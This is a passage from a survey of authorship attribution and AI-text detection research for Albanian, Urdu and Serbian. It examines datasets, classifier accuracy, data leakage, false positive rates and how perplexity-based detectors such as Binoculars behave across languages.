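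Dialect is the other complication. In *Classification of Albanian Social Media Posts into Toskë and Gegë dialects*, Ismajli, Gjoni and colleagues explain that standard Albanian is based on Tosk, while Gheg is spoken mostly in northern Albania, Kosovo, Montenegro and North Macedonia, and that the two differ in vocabulary, pronunciation and grammar. The news sites in A3C-e are based in Albania, Kosovo and North Macedonia, so a classifier could use regional words to detect where a columnist works without identifying the person.

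Software does not yet reliably distinguish Gheg from Tosk. Ismajli and colleagues collected 1,660 words and sentences, pairing each Gheg item with a Tosk equivalent. Their best model, a recurrent neural network, was right 79.9% of the time, against 73.1% for both XGBoost and a support vector machine. The neural network was tested on a different set of items from the other two models, so the gap is approximate. XGBoost recognised 98% of the Tosk items but only 47% of the Gheg ones, labelling the rest as Tosk. The researchers warn that translating every Gheg item into Tosk probably obscured natural markers of dialect.

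Hoxha and Baxhaku classed 2,192 articles from a Kosovo publisher as Gheg and found that the language-identification tools did about as well on them as on standard Albanian. But newspapers in Kosovo mostly use the standard language, so these articles may contain less Gheg than the label suggests.

### AI-written Albanian

Web and preprint searches in English and Albanian, up to December 2026, found no study that tests an AI-text detector on Albanian. The nearest regional benchmark, by Macko and Kopal, does not include Albanian. Some commercial detectors may accept Albanian text, but that does not show they are accurate on it.

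Such a study is clearly needed. Basholli, Dajci and colleagues, in *Mbi mundësitë e përdorimit të ChatGPD në arsimin e lartë* ("On the possibilities of using ChatGPT in higher education"), believe that language models could transform most teaching in Albania's universities. The closest related classifier from 2026, described in Tata, Ajdarim and Besimi's *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Detecting Fake News*, detects fake news. It reached 92% accuracy on 3,994 Albanian articles, using 54 features that include punctuation patterns. That figure does not measure AI detection, because whether an article is false is a different question from whether a machine wrote it.

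Research on Kazakh gives some idea of what to expect in Albanian. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that detectors trained on English wrongly flagged human-written Kazakh and missed machine text. Detectors fine-tuned for the task flagged short human texts and failed when the researchers converted Kazakh from Cyrillic to Latin letters. Dropping the dots from "ë" in Albanian is a much smaller change than switching alphabets, so it may harm detection less, but nobody has measured the effect.

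A3C-e could supply the human-written half of an Albanian dataset, since anyone can download it. The columns would need sorting by date, because some may be newer than ChatGPT. The Kazakh researchers used only text that was public before 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT launched, and even then about a third of the human passages they sampled were defective.

Spelling could also mislead a detector. Language models normally write "ë" and "ç", but many people don't, so a detector trained on ordinary social media posts and machine text might learn to treat the absence of these letters as a sign of human writing. It would then be more likely to flag people who spell carefully, and anyone could evade it by replacing the two letters. Randomly replacing them in both the human and the machine training texts, as Hoxha and Baxhaku did with their news articles, would weaken that cue.

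## Urdu: columnists and the first AI-text detector

Researchers have built and tested detectors for AI-written text in Urdu, the national language of Pakistan, but not in Albanian. Urdu also has an authorship attribution corpus with nearly twice as many columnists as the Albanian one.

### Ninety-four columnists

Zulqarnain Nazir, Khurram Shahzad and colleagues built that corpus because earlier Urdu studies had offered fewer than 20 candidate authors, which they considered far from real conditions. Their abstract, in ScienceGate's *learning techniques* listing, describes 21,938 news articles by 94 authors. Misini and colleagues, who call the corpus UNAAC-20, say that software scraped the columns from the web and people then checked them. The corpus has 2.6 million tokens, so an article averages about 120, against 924 words for an Albanian column. The Urdu task is therefore harder, with more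 candidates and shorter texts.

The team selected 194 stylometric features that apply to Urdu from the hundreds used in earlier studies. They ran 66 experiments on two corpora, comparing four traditional classifiers with three neural networks. A convolutional neural network, which detects distinctive patterns in short runs of words, did best. Its F1 was 0.989 on an older corpus and 0.910 on UNAAC-20, where random guessing would be right about 1% of the time.

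The two scores show how much an easy test can exaggerate a method's performance, although the corpora differ in more than the number of authors. As with the Albanian columns, topic and newspaper may account for part of the score on the Urdu columns.

Other Urdu studies report similar figures. Sarwar and Hassan (2021), in *Urdu AI*, reached an accuracy of 94.03%. According to Habib and colleagues, Khan and colleagues (2024) paired a support vector machine with each of six boosting algorithms related to XGBoost. The pairing with CatBoost did best, with a success rate of 92% on the UACV-22 corpus. These figures don't show which method is best, because each study used different texts and authors.

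### The UHAT detector

Machine-written Urdu first appeared in multilingual datasets such as M4. Ammar, Hadi and Butt (2025), in *AI-Generated Text Detection in Low-Resource Languages*, built what appears to be the first dataset and detector devoted only to distinguishing human-written from AI-written Urdu. Their dataset, UHAT, has 1,800 human texts from literature collections, BBC Urdu, Urdu Wikipedia and news sites, and 1,800 AI texts that GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Kimi produced by rephrasing the human ones. According to the paper, all three models rephrased every text, which would give 5,400 AI texts, so the team probably kept one version of each.

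Rephrasing gives both halves of the dataset the same subjects, so a detector can't separate them by topic alone. But the detector learns to recognise rewritten human prose, which may differ from what a model writes from a one-line request.

The classifiers accept only a limited length of text, so the team split anything over 450 characters, about 100 Urdu words, into overlapping chunks. This turned 3,600 texts into 7,667 chunks. They fine-tuned three multilingual models on 6,133 of them, used 767 for validation (deciding when to stop training) and tested on the remaining 767. The best model, mDeBERTa, classified 700 of the 767 test chunks correctly (91.26%). Labelling every chunk as human would have scored 55%.

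The paper's text and tables give no false positive rate, but it can be worked out from the published scores. The 67 errors include human chunks that the model flagged and AI chunks that it missed, and the split between them affects precision and F1. If the team averaged each measure over the two classes in proportion to their size, which is a common default, the only split that matches the published precision of 0.9232 and F1 of 0.9129 is 62 human chunks flagged and 5 AI chunks missed.

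The precision can be checked by hand. The model labelled 400 chunks as AI, 338 of them correctly (0.845), and 367 as human, 362 of them correctly (0.986). The test set has 343 AI chunks and 424 human ones, so the weighted average is:

(343 × 0.845 + 424 × 0.986) ÷ 767 = 0.923

The same calculation gives one exact match for each of the other models.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Human chunks flagged, of 424 | AI chunks missed, of 343 |
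|---|---|---|---|---|
| mDeBERTa | 91.26% | 0.913 | 62 (14.6%) | 5 (1.5%) |
| DistilBERT, multilingual | 89.57% | 0.896 | 61 (14.4%) | 19 (5.5%) |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 89.05% | 0.891 | 74 (17.5%) | 10 (2.9%) |

So the best detector wrongly flagged about one human-written chunk in seven. That is far too many for checking whether students wrote their own work, the use Ammar and colleagues propose. An essay usually fills several chunks, and the team scored each chunk separately. If a teacher treated a single flagged chunk as proof, and errors were independent, about 47% of honest students with four-chunk essays would be accused. Requiring most of the chunks to be flagged would reduce that number, but the paper does not test any rule for whole documents.

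The errors are so lopsided that the cut-off is probably part of the problem. Since mDeBERTa missed only five AI chunks, a stricter cut-off might have worked better, but checking this would require the individual scores.

The ranking of the other two models is unreliable. XLM-RoBERTa classified four fewer test chunks correctly than DistilBERT, but was ahead in an earlier set of scores. The paper calls those earlier scores training results, but they correspond to whole numbers of the 767 validation chunks.

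### Pieces of one text in training and test data

The team cut the texts into chunks before dividing them into training, validation and test sets. The sets contain almost exactly 80%, 10% and 10% of the chunks, as expected if the software shuffled the chunks without keeping those from the same text together. The dataset therefore probably has the same leak as the Albanian novels, with chunks of one text in both the training and the test data.

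By a rough calculation, at least 460 of the 767 test chunks probably had another piece of the same text, with the same label, in the training data. The team cut up 1,657 texts and left 1,943 whole, so about three quarters of all chunks came from a text with at least one other piece. In a random division, each of those other pieces has an 80% chance of being in the training set.

Judging by the total character counts, neighbouring chunks share only about 50 characters, or a dozen words, so exact repetition is a small part of the problem. Chunks of the same text also share a writer, a subject and a source, and a fine-tuned model can learn to associate these with a label. Pairing human and AI texts can lower the score, because a model that has memorised the names in a human article from the training data will lean towards the wrong answer on its AI version in the test data. The leak probably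 raised the score overall, but the paper doesn't include enough information to estimate by how much. Putting each human text and its AI version in the same set before splitting them into chunks would have avoided the problem.

Length may be another cue, since the AI texts averaged 748 characters and the human ones 889. Cutting the texts into chunks of at most 450 characters hides most of this difference, but short texts and the last chunks of long ones still vary in length. Testing a classifier that uses only chunk length would show how much this matters.

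### Sentences of 150 words

Ammar and colleagues also compared the human and AI halves of the dataset statistically and found significant differences on five of six measures. The human texts had a more varied vocabulary, with an average type-token ratio (the number of different words divided by the total number of words) of 0.709, against 0.674 for the AI texts. The ratio normally falls as a text gets longer, and the human texts were longer, so the gap would probably be wider between texts of equal length. Word length also differed significantly, but the difference was small (3.53 characters against 3.48).

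The reported sentence lengths are hard to believe. The paper gives an average sentence length of 144 words in the human texts and 152 in the AI ones, but the texts average only 198 and 165 words. The average sentence would then take up 73% of the average human text and 92% of the average AI text.

The software most likely did not recognize the Urdu full stop. Urdu ends a sentence with a short dash on the line (۔), which computers store as a different character from the English full stop. A program that looks only for the English one finds almost no sentence endings in Urdu and treats most texts as a single sentence. This is an inference, since the paper does not name the tool that split the sentences.

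The figures may instead be in characters, which the paper mislabelled as words. A sentence of 144 characters would have about 32 words, which is long but believable. But the reported variation in sentence length is 13.4 for humans and 4.1 for AI, and if those were characters, the AI sentences would all be nearly the same length. A missed full stop explains the low figure better, because a text counted as one sentence has no variation in sentence length.

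Ammar and colleagues suggest that differences in sentence length may reflect the "overly structured nature" of AI text. If the software did miss the full stops, two of their five significant differences do not measure sentences. This would not affect the detector's accuracy, because the models take the text as input, not these statistics.

### Spaces, letters and English words

Other features of Urdu besides the full stop also cause problems for tools made for English. Urdu uses an extended Arabic alphabet, usually in a sloping style called Nastaliq, and most letters join to the next one. Ammar and colleagues name three difficulties for language software: finding where words begin and end, the mixing of English into Urdu, and the many forms a word can take.

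Spaces don't reliably mark word boundaries in Urdu. Some letters never join the one that follows, so two words can look separate even if the writer typed no space between them. A single word can also contain a space, as *khubsurat* ("beautiful") sometimes does. *Detection of Human and Machine-Authored Fake News in Urdu* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts words with a tokeniser that splits Urdu at spaces, so the tokeniser would count *khubsurat* as one word or two depending on who typed it.

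Spacing therefore raises the same doubts as the missing dots on the Albanian "ë", both for identifying authors and for detecting AI.

English words cause a similar problem, because a writer can spell "computer" in Urdu or Latin letters, and a tokeniser cuts the two versions into different pieces. The Arabic and Urdu forms of the letter *kaf* also look much alike in many positions but have different character codes, so a computer may treat two words that look the same as different.

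To reduce such differences, Ammar and colleagues standardised the character codes in their texts and removed vowel marks, extra spaces and special characters, but kept Urdu punctuation. This should also have removed formatting clues like the double spaces in the arXiv abstracts. Anyone who uses the detector has to clean new texts in the same way, or they will contain characters that were not in the training data. The dataset is mostly edited prose, which has less English and more regular spelling than messages people type on their phones.

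### Other tests on Urdu

Ali and colleagues avoided one of UHAT's weaknesses by setting aside 20% of their human texts for testing before generating any AI versions. They used four existing collections of true and fake Urdu news and had GPT-4o rewrite every item. Their detector used one fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa model to classify a text as human- or machine-written and another to classify it as true or fake.

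The team also checked the AI texts and found that 712 of the 10,083 rewrites in the first collection differed in length from the original by 20%. Of these, 403 contained information that was not in the original, and 100 began with a phrase such as "Certainly!". In the other 209, GPT-4o asked for the article instead of rewriting it. A detector trained on such texts could score well by recognising chatbot phrases. The team changed the instructions and regenerated those texts.

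| Collection | Texts on the human side | Accuracy on both questions together |
|---|---|---|
| Ax-to-Grind | Urdu headlines | 0.77 |
| UFN2023 | Urdu headlines, many of the fake ones translated from English | 0.87 |
| UFN Augmented Corpus | Articles translated from English | 0.94 |
| Bend the Truth | Urdu articles, the fake ones by hired journalists | 0.81 |

An answer counted as right only if both labels were right, so accuracy on the human-or-machine question alone must be at least as high as these figures. The best result, on the UFN Augmented Corpus, is the least informative about Urdu writers because Google Translate produced the "human" articles, under human supervision. The detector was therefore separating one machine's Urdu from another's. The 0.81 on Bend the Truth is a better guide because people wrote those articles in Urdu, but it is based on only about 520 test texts. Ali and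 colleagues also report low accuracy in cross-domain tests.

M4 offers a simpler Urdu test, with 500 news texts written by people and 500 by ChatGPT. ChatGPT wrote each article from a headline instead of rephrasing an existing one, which makes the task closer to catching someone who asks a chatbot for an article. Wang and colleagues also helped to organise two contests, SemEval-2024 Task 8 and GenAI Content Detection Task 1. Both ranked multilingual entries by a single score for all languages, so a team's rank doesn't show how well its system handled Urdu.

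Across M4, Wang and colleagues found that detectors facing an unfamiliar kind of text or an unfamiliar generator tended to mistake machine text for human writing. On UHAT, mDeBERTa mostly made the opposite error, with 62 of its 67 mistakes labelling human writing as machine text. UHAT's test chunks came from the same sources and the same three generators as its training chunks, so these error rates are a poor guide to how the detector would classify a student's essay or an article by a newer model.

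## Serbian: novels, thesis abstracts and two alphabets

Unlike Albanian, Serbian is written in two alphabets, Cyrillic and Latin. It is also so close to Croatian, Bosnian and Montenegrin that speakers of the four mostly understand one another. Both features can spoil a detector's training data.

### Two alphabets and three close relatives

Serbian readers use both the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets, so they recognise "кућа" and "kuća" as the same word, meaning "house". A computer encodes the two spellings with entirely different characters, even though the last letters look identical. Stylometric software counts them as two different words, and a tokeniser splits them into different pieces. A detector trained on one alphabet may therefore fail on the other, as detectors did when researchers converted Kazakh from Cyrillic to Latin letters. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* recommends converting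 all texts to one script before running a detector, or training the detector on both scripts.

Converting Serbian text from Cyrillic to Latin is safer than the reverse. The two alphabets match almost letter for letter, but Latin writes three Cyrillic letters as pairs (lj, nj and dž). Because "nj" stands for one Cyrillic letter in *knjiga* ("book") but two in *injekcija* ("injection"), a program that converts Latin to Cyrillic needs a list of exceptions.

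The two alphabets also affect which texts researchers collect as Serbian. Builders of large web datasets sort pages by language with an automatic classifier. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such classifier, OpenLID-v2, recognised Serbian only in Cyrillic and labelled Serbian in Latin script as Bosnian or Croatian. OpenLID-v2 had sorted the pages of HPLT 3.0, one of the two largest multilingual collections for training language models, and a manual inspection showed that half of the collection's "Bosnian" was Serbian in Latin script.

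Human Serbian texts drawn from such a collection would all be in Cyrillic. Latin script is common in private and non-governmental writing, so the sample would probably lean towards official prose, and a detector trained on it would have few examples of how people write to each other. A Bosnian sample from the same collection would be half Serbian.

Fedorova and colleagues added Latin-script Serbian to the training data for the next version, OpenLID-v3, and tested it on three sets of texts. The model rarely labelled other languages as Serbian, but it missed about half or more of the Latin-script Serbian.

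| Test set | Serbian items | Share recognised as Serbian | Share of "Serbian" labels that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 94 | 31% | 100% |
| Sentences from parliamentary debates | 1,060 | 54% | 95% |
| Web pages, relabelled by hand | 110 | 50% | 100% |

Much of the missing Serbian is still labelled as another language. Judging by the published scores, OpenLID-v3 labelled 43 users in the Twitter test as Bosnian, but only 16 of them were.

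A human reader can usually tell the standard languages apart by a few markers. Serbian normally has *mleko* for "milk" where Croatian and Bosnian have *mlijeko*, and for "I will vote" it tends to use *ću da glasam* rather than the Croatian *ću glasati*. The classifiers gave these markers too little weight. Fedorova and colleagues examined 50 Serbian texts that the software had misclassified as Bosnian, and in 44% of them the cause was vocabulary that Serbian shares with Bosnian but not with Croatian, which outweighed the spelling. About a fifth of all the errors they examined involved texts that they considered totally ambiguous.

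The closeness of these languages is also an advantage. XLM-RoBERTa, the multilingual model behind many fine-tuned detectors, was trained on about four billion tokens of Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian text, so it is much better prepared for Serbian than for a language with no large relatives. Serbian has been slower to appear in benchmarks. MultiSocial, the dataset by Macko and colleagues, covers Croatian and Slovenian but not Serbian.

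### Novels in seven languages

Research on Serbian authorship is better off because a European project collected comparable sets of old novels in different languages. Each set has 100 novels first published between 1840 and 1920, chosen to give a mix of lengths, periods, famous and forgotten books, and male and female authors. *Fifteen Writers and Their Digital Imprints in Numbers, Images and Words* (Krstev, 2026) describes the Serbian set, SrpELTeC. Volunteers corrected the scanned text, and software then labelled every word with its part of speech and its lemma (dictionary form).

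In 2022, Škorić and colleagues used 700 of these novels for an authorship attribution study in German, English, French, Hungarian, Portuguese, Slovenian and Serbian. They cut each novel into chunks of 10,000 tokens, counting punctuation marks as tokens, and discarded the shorter remainder. This gave 7,051 chunks of nearly 8,000 words each.

They prepared each chunk in four versions. An invented Serbian sentence, *Stara žena je ušla u kuću* ("The old woman went into the house"), shows how the versions differ:

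| Version | The sentence becomes | What the software counts |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Stara žena je ušla u kuću | 800 most frequent words |
| Lemmas | star žena biti ući u kuća | 800 most frequent lemmas |
| Parts of speech | ADJ NOUN AUX VERB ADP NOUN | 300 most frequent runs of three |
| Masked words | ADJ NOUN AUX VERB u NOUN | 500 most frequent runs of two |

Lemmas matter in Serbian because a noun's ending changes with its role in the sentence, so "house" can appear as *kuća*, *kuće*, *kući*, *kuću* or *kućom*. The masked version hides the topic words and keeps prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation. Each version captures something different about a writer, and the last two contain little information about the plot.

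For each version, the team measured the distance between every pair of chunks with a relative of Burrows's Delta called Cosine Delta. Like Delta, it starts from z-scores, but instead of averaging the differences between two lists of them, it compares their overall pattern:

distance = 1 − Σ (zA × zB) ÷ (√Σ zA² × √Σ zB²)

Here zA and zB are the z-scores of one feature in chunks A and B, and the sums run over all features. Two chunks that overuse and underuse the same words have a distance near 0, while unrelated chunks have a distance near 1.

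The team added a fifth measure from multilingual BERT, which turns text into lists of numbers that reflect words in their context. They fed in each chunk sentence by sentence, averaged the results into one list per chunk, and compared the lists. They did not fine-tune the model, so it had no training in telling authors apart.

### Combining the distances

Škorić and colleagues then combined the separate distances into one, using the mean, the product, the minimum, the maximum or the norm (a kind of average that gives more weight to large values). In an invented example, a chunk's distance from a text by its true author is 0.80 in all four versions, while its distances from a text by another author are 0.70, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.95. The first version, word counts, would pick the wrong author if used alone, perhaps because both books are about a war. The mean would pick the right one, because it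 is 0.80 for the true author and 0.875 for the other. The minimum would still pick the wrong one, because 0.70 is lower than 0.80.

They also tried a weighted mean. A very small neural network learned how much each distance should count by predicting whether pairs of chunks had the same author. To avoid testing a language on weights learned from it, they used weights from other languages. For Serbian they chose the French weights because they were closest to those learned from Serbian. That choice relied on the Serbian answers, but it made almost no difference, since weights learned from the six other languages together did nearly as well.

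The test was strict. It covered only authors with at least two novels, and the software assigned each chunk to the author of the most similar chunk in the whole collection, leaving out all chunks from the same novel. This rule prevents matches between pieces of one book, which may have inflated the Albanian and Lithuanian scores. The software also had about 74 authors to choose from, since by Krstev's description the Serbian collection has eleven authors with three novels each, one with five, and the rest with one each.

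The published Serbian accuracies all correspond to whole numbers out of 305 chunks:

| Method | Accuracy on Serbian | Chunks right, of 305 |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.728 | 222 |
| Parts of speech | 0.728 | 222 |
| Lemmas | 0.708 | 216 |
| Masked words | 0.702 | 214 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.492 | 150 |
| Minimum of the first four | 0.734 | 224 |
| Maximum of the first four | 0.754 | 230 |
| Norm of the first four | 0.787 | 240 |
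| Mean of the first four | 0.797 | 243 |
| Mean with French weights | 0.797 | 243 |
| Product of the first four | 0.800 | 244 |

Parts of speech did exactly as well as words on Serbian, which is good evidence that grammar alone can distinguish writers. Lemmas did slightly worse than words, even though Serbian is highly inflected. In Slovenian, a related language, lemmas did better than words.

Combining the four versions raised the number of correct chunks from 222 to 244. Škorić and colleagues found this improvement statistically significant, but their test treats each chunk as independent evidence. If the collection had the same make-up in 2022, the 305 chunks come from about 38 novels, or eight chunks per novel. A gain of 22 chunks could reflect better results on only three or four books. The best combination also beat the best single version in all seven languages, which strengthens the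 case for combining.

| Language | Words | Best single version | Multilingual BERT | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungarian | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.699 | 0.997 |
| German | 0.920 | 0.921 | 0.713 | 0.955 |
| Portuguese | 0.725 | 0.811 | 0.593 | 0.879 |
| English | 0.818 | 0.835 | 0.556 | 0.842 |
| French | 0.756 | 0.756 | 0.444 | 0.835 |
| Serbian | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.492 | 0.800 |
| Slovenian | 0.719 | 0.773 | 0.504 | 0.792 |

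The last column slightly overstates performance because it reports the best of 14 combinations for each language, and the winner varied. The ranking also shows little about the languages themselves, because each has its own novelists and some groups of writers are easier to tell apart than others. English came only fourth, behind Hungarian, which has far fewer digital resources.

Multilingual BERT was the worst method in every language. Its distances averaged 0.0085, against 0.9998 for the stylometric methods, so when the team combined the distances, BERT's hardly affected the mean and always determined the minimum. Including BERT in the minimum lowered the Serbian score to 0.492, the same as its score alone. Fine-tuning would probably help, as the team expects.

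By distance, the nearest match for *Beogradske tajne* ("Belgrade's Secrets"), which Serbian library catalogues list as anonymous, was Pera Todorović. The team then learned that some historians had also suspected him. Agreement between two independent methods is some evidence that he wrote it. But the method could only pick an author from the collection, and Todorović's works are among the longest there, which gives him more chunks that could match by chance.

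These results don't show that the method would work on short texts. The team chose chunks of 10,000 tokens after trials in which the standard methods were less accurate on chunks of 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. Even 2,000 tokens is far longer than most texts that someone might want to check for AI writing.

### Fifteen writers

Krstev's own study helps to explain what such methods detect in Serbian. It describes 49 works by fifteen writers, each with at least three works in the extended collection, but does not test whether software can identify the writers.

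Sentence length differs most visibly between authors. Janko Veselinović averages 7.9 words per sentence and Čedomilj Mijatović 26.9, while the average for the whole corpus is 13.4. Punctuation marks make up 24.8% of Veselinović's tokens but just over 15% of Todorović's. Adjectives range from 3.1% of the text in Veselinović to 7.5% in Milutin Uskoković.

Some of these differences come from the kind of story rather than unconscious habit. Veselinović is among the writers who use the most direct speech, while Mijatović and Todorović use the least. Dialogue tends to have short sentences, many dashes and few adjectives, so the choice to use more of it can produce several of the measured differences. Veselinović's figures might be quite different in an essay.

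Vocabulary likewise reflects both style and subject. The most frequent noun in both Mijatović and Todorović is *knez* ("prince"), and in Draga Gavrilović it is *ljubav* ("love"). The masked and part-of-speech versions in the 2022 study leave out such nouns.

Like the type-token ratio, the share of words that occur only once depends on text length. It is 14% for Đura Jakšić, whose works in the corpus total about 56,000 words, and 5.7% for Jakov Ignjatović, whose works total 371,000. Krstev concludes that an accurate comparison of writers would need samples of equal size. Spelling is another complication because the corpus contains both *čovek* and *čovjek* for "man", so spelling can reveal a writer's region, as dialect words can in Albanian.

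Krstev pools each writer's works, so the figures do not show whether Mijatović's sentences are equally long in all his novels. This matters because attribution depends on writers varying less between their own books than they differ from each other. The 2022 results suggest that this is often true in Serbian, but not for about a fifth of the chunks.

### Thesis abstracts rewritten by ChatGPT

The main Serbian study on AI-written text uses much shorter and more modern material. For *Comparison of algorithms for the recognition of ChatGPT paraphrased texts*, Kartelj, Mladenović and Vujičić Stanković (2025) collected one set of doctoral thesis abstracts in English and one in Serbian, and had ChatGPT 4.0 paraphrase them. They wanted to detect plagiarism disguised by machine paraphrasing.

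The researchers trained 19 common classification algorithms to separate the originals from the paraphrases, using counts of either single words or character sequences of several lengths. For comparison, they also ran ZeroGPT, a commercial detector. Accuracy reached at least 95% on the English abstracts and just over 85% on the Serbian ones.

ChatGPT often did not paraphrase the Serbian abstracts. The team's analysis of the paraphrases suggests that this explains the weaker detection results, rather than AI text being harder to detect in Serbian.

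| | English | Serbian |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences left unchanged | 3.2% | 33.2% |
| Paraphrases with at least one unchanged sentence | 16% | 63% |

If the affected Serbian abstracts were about as long as the others, roughly half of their sentences (33.2 ÷ 63, or 53%) were still written by a human, yet the dataset labels these abstracts as AI-generated. The human-written sentences contain no signs of AI for a classifier to detect. A classifier trained on them may even learn to treat ordinary Serbian academic phrases as signs of AI, and so flag more human writing as AI-generated.

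Kartelj and colleagues attribute this to ChatGPT's weaker ability to paraphrase in smaller languages. Their results from varying the model's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, fit this explanation. Changing the temperature affected the average numbers of words and sentences in English but had little or no effect in Serbian, as one would expect if the model was mostly copying.

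The English abstracts may also have been unusually easy to classify. Serbian doctoral theses carry abstracts in both languages, and *New Textual Corpora for Serbian Language Modeling* (2024) describes 7,687 such pairs from the national repository of theses. If the English set came from theses like these, native Serbian speakers wrote most of its human half. ChatGPT would then have turned second-language English into its own polished style, a bigger change than rewording a native English speaker's prose. Testing on abstracts from British or American universities would show whether this matters.

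The 85% figure therefore measures detection of partial rewriting by one model. It is weak evidence of how well detection would work on a Serbian thesis written entirely by a chatbot, which would contain no human sentences. Newer models write better Serbian and probably copy less, which would make the labels more accurate, but their prose may also be closer to a good human writer's.

Even if the 85% accuracy figure is right, it is too low for judging individuals. If the error rate were the same for human and AI text, the classifier would wrongly flag about 15 of every 100 human abstracts.

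The same researchers found a harder case in folklore. In *Semantic Integrity and AI-Generated "Authentic" Folklore*, Mladenović, Kartelj and Vujičić Stanković (2025) had language models rewrite Serbian texts from national digital archives, keeping the structure, rhythm and vocabulary but slightly changing the meaning, for example by giving a hero a different motive. Classifiers that the team had trained to detect rephrasing often failed on the results. The thesis abstracts posed the same problem, but here the models were told to preserve the style, which leaves a style-based detector with little evidence. For archives, the team recommends tracking where a text came from, comparing it with other versions and asking experts to read it.

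### Detection tools on Serbian text

Students and editors in Belgrade are more likely to use a detection website than to train a classifier. Turnitin, which many universities use to check student work, offers AI detection in seven languages, not including Serbian. *Detect Me If You Can* (Jovanović, Bukumira and colleagues, 2024) works towards a framework for comparing detection tools across languages.

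The Belgrade magazine Vreme ran a much more informal trial. Its journalists asked ChatGPT about its own style and got two texts from it on whether social networks affect mental health, one typical of AI and one meant to seem more human. They then put AI-generated text on this subject through several detectors.

- GPTZero was 90% sure that a chatbot had written it. After the journalists deleted the last question mark, GPTZero was 72% sure that a person had written it.
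- Sidekicker put the AI share at 90%, then at 85% and 77% when they ran the text again.
- Justdone gave 84% on the first run and 71% on the second.
- Free detectors that they found through Google mostly labelled the text as entirely human-written.

The journalists tested very few texts and reported no test on human writing, so their results give no false positive rate. But they are enough to show that Sidekicker is unreliable, whatever its average accuracy, because it gave an unchanged text three different scores. With a cut-off at 80%, it would have flagged the text twice and cleared it the third time. GPTZero's scores might also vary between runs. The journalists do not report running the original text through GPTZero a second time, so the question mark may not have caused the change.

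Vreme also suggests looking for long dashes, since ChatGPT favours a longer dash than Serbian writers normally use, but it warns that the dash is popular in Serbian. Serbian novelists often open a line of dialogue with a dash, so a rule that counted dashes without checking their length or position would flag a lot of human-written fiction.

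## Seven Central European languages: predictability scores against trained classifiers

Macko and Kopal tested ten detectors in seven Central European languages, including Croatian and Slovenian, both closely related to Serbian. Detectors fine-tuned on labelled texts from the region did far better than statistical ones, which score how predictable a text is to a language model. This is partly because a predictability score depends on how well the scoring model handles the language and how its tokeniser splits words.

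### How a predictability score works

A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity measures how well those predictions matched the actual text:

log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log p(xᵢ)

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

Here L is the number of tokens, xᵢ is the token at position i, and p(xᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to that token given all the tokens before it. The sum runs over all positions, and log is the natural logarithm.

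Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The log-perplexity is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.8, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. If the first probability were 0.01 instead of 0.5, the perplexity would be 7.5.

Perplexity alone is a weak test, because the detector doesn't see the prompt. GPT-4, asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, wrote a text with a higher perplexity than the average human one, since those two words rarely appear together. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. Their detector, Binoculars, divides a text's log-perplexity by the value to expect if a machine had chosen the words at the same points:

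Binoculars score = log-perplexity ÷ log cross-perplexity

log cross-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σᵢ Σᵥ qᵢ(v) × log pᵢ(v)

In the second formula, v runs over every token in the vocabulary. The scoring model gives token v the probability pᵢ(v) at position i, and a second, closely related model gives it qᵢ(v). The two models must share a tokeniser.

In an invented example, the next word can only be "mat" or "roof". The scoring model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the second model gives them 0.8 and 0.2. The expected surprise is −(0.8 × log 0.7 + 0.2 × log 0.3) = 0.53. If the text has "mat", the actual surprise is −log 0.7 = 0.36, and the ratio of actual to expected surprise is 0.68. If it has "roof", the ratio is 2.29.

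People choose unexpected words more often than models do, so human texts score about 1 on average. Binoculars labels any text that scores below 0.901 as machine-written. The capybara text scored 0.73, so Binoculars correctly labeled it machine-written. On English texts, Hans and colleagues report catching over 90% of ChatGPT's output while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human texts.

Fast-DetectGPT also compares a text with what a model would have expected. As Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, define it, the score is:

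score = (log p(x) − μ) ÷ σ

Here log p(x) is the log-probability of the whole text x. To get μ and σ, the detector draws thousands of alternatives for each token, keeping the preceding words as they are, and takes the mean and standard deviation of the resulting log-probabilities. A score of 3, which is typical of machine text, means that the text's log-probability is three standard deviations above that mean. Human text scores close to 0. The method is about 340 times faster than DetectGPT, which scores around a hundred rewritten versions of each text.

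### How an English cut-off fails in another language

The invented figures below are for a machine text and a human text of the same length in each of three languages. The scoring model handles English well and language B poorly. It also handles language C well, but its tokeniser cuts C's words into nearly twice as many pieces. Total surprise is the sum of −log p over all tokens.

| Invented text | Total surprise | Tokens | Log-perplexity | Log cross-perplexity | Binoculars score |
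|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, machine | 187 | 110 | 1.70 | 2.10 | 0.81 |
| English, human | 253 | 110 | 2.30 | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| Language B, machine | 363 | 110 | 3.30 | 3.00 | 1.10 |
| Language B, human | 429 | 110 | 3.90 | 3.10 | 1.26 |
| Language C, machine | 220 | 200 | 1.10 | 1.36 | 0.81 |
| Language C, human | 300 | 200 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.05 |

In English, a log-perplexity cut-off of 2.0 separates the two texts, with anything lower counting as machine-written. The same cut-off labels both texts as human in language B and both as machine-written in language C. Once a model has read the first piece of a long word, it can often predict the remaining pieces with near certainty. Those pieces add little surprise but increase the number of tokens, which lowers the text's log-perplexity.

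Binoculars works in language C because the expected surprise falls along with the actual surprise. It fails in language B, where both texts score above 0.901. Models that are weak in a language probably make many confident but wrong predictions, which raise the ratio. Hans and colleagues found that random sequences of tokens scored about 1.35, and text in a language where the models are very weak may score partway toward that.

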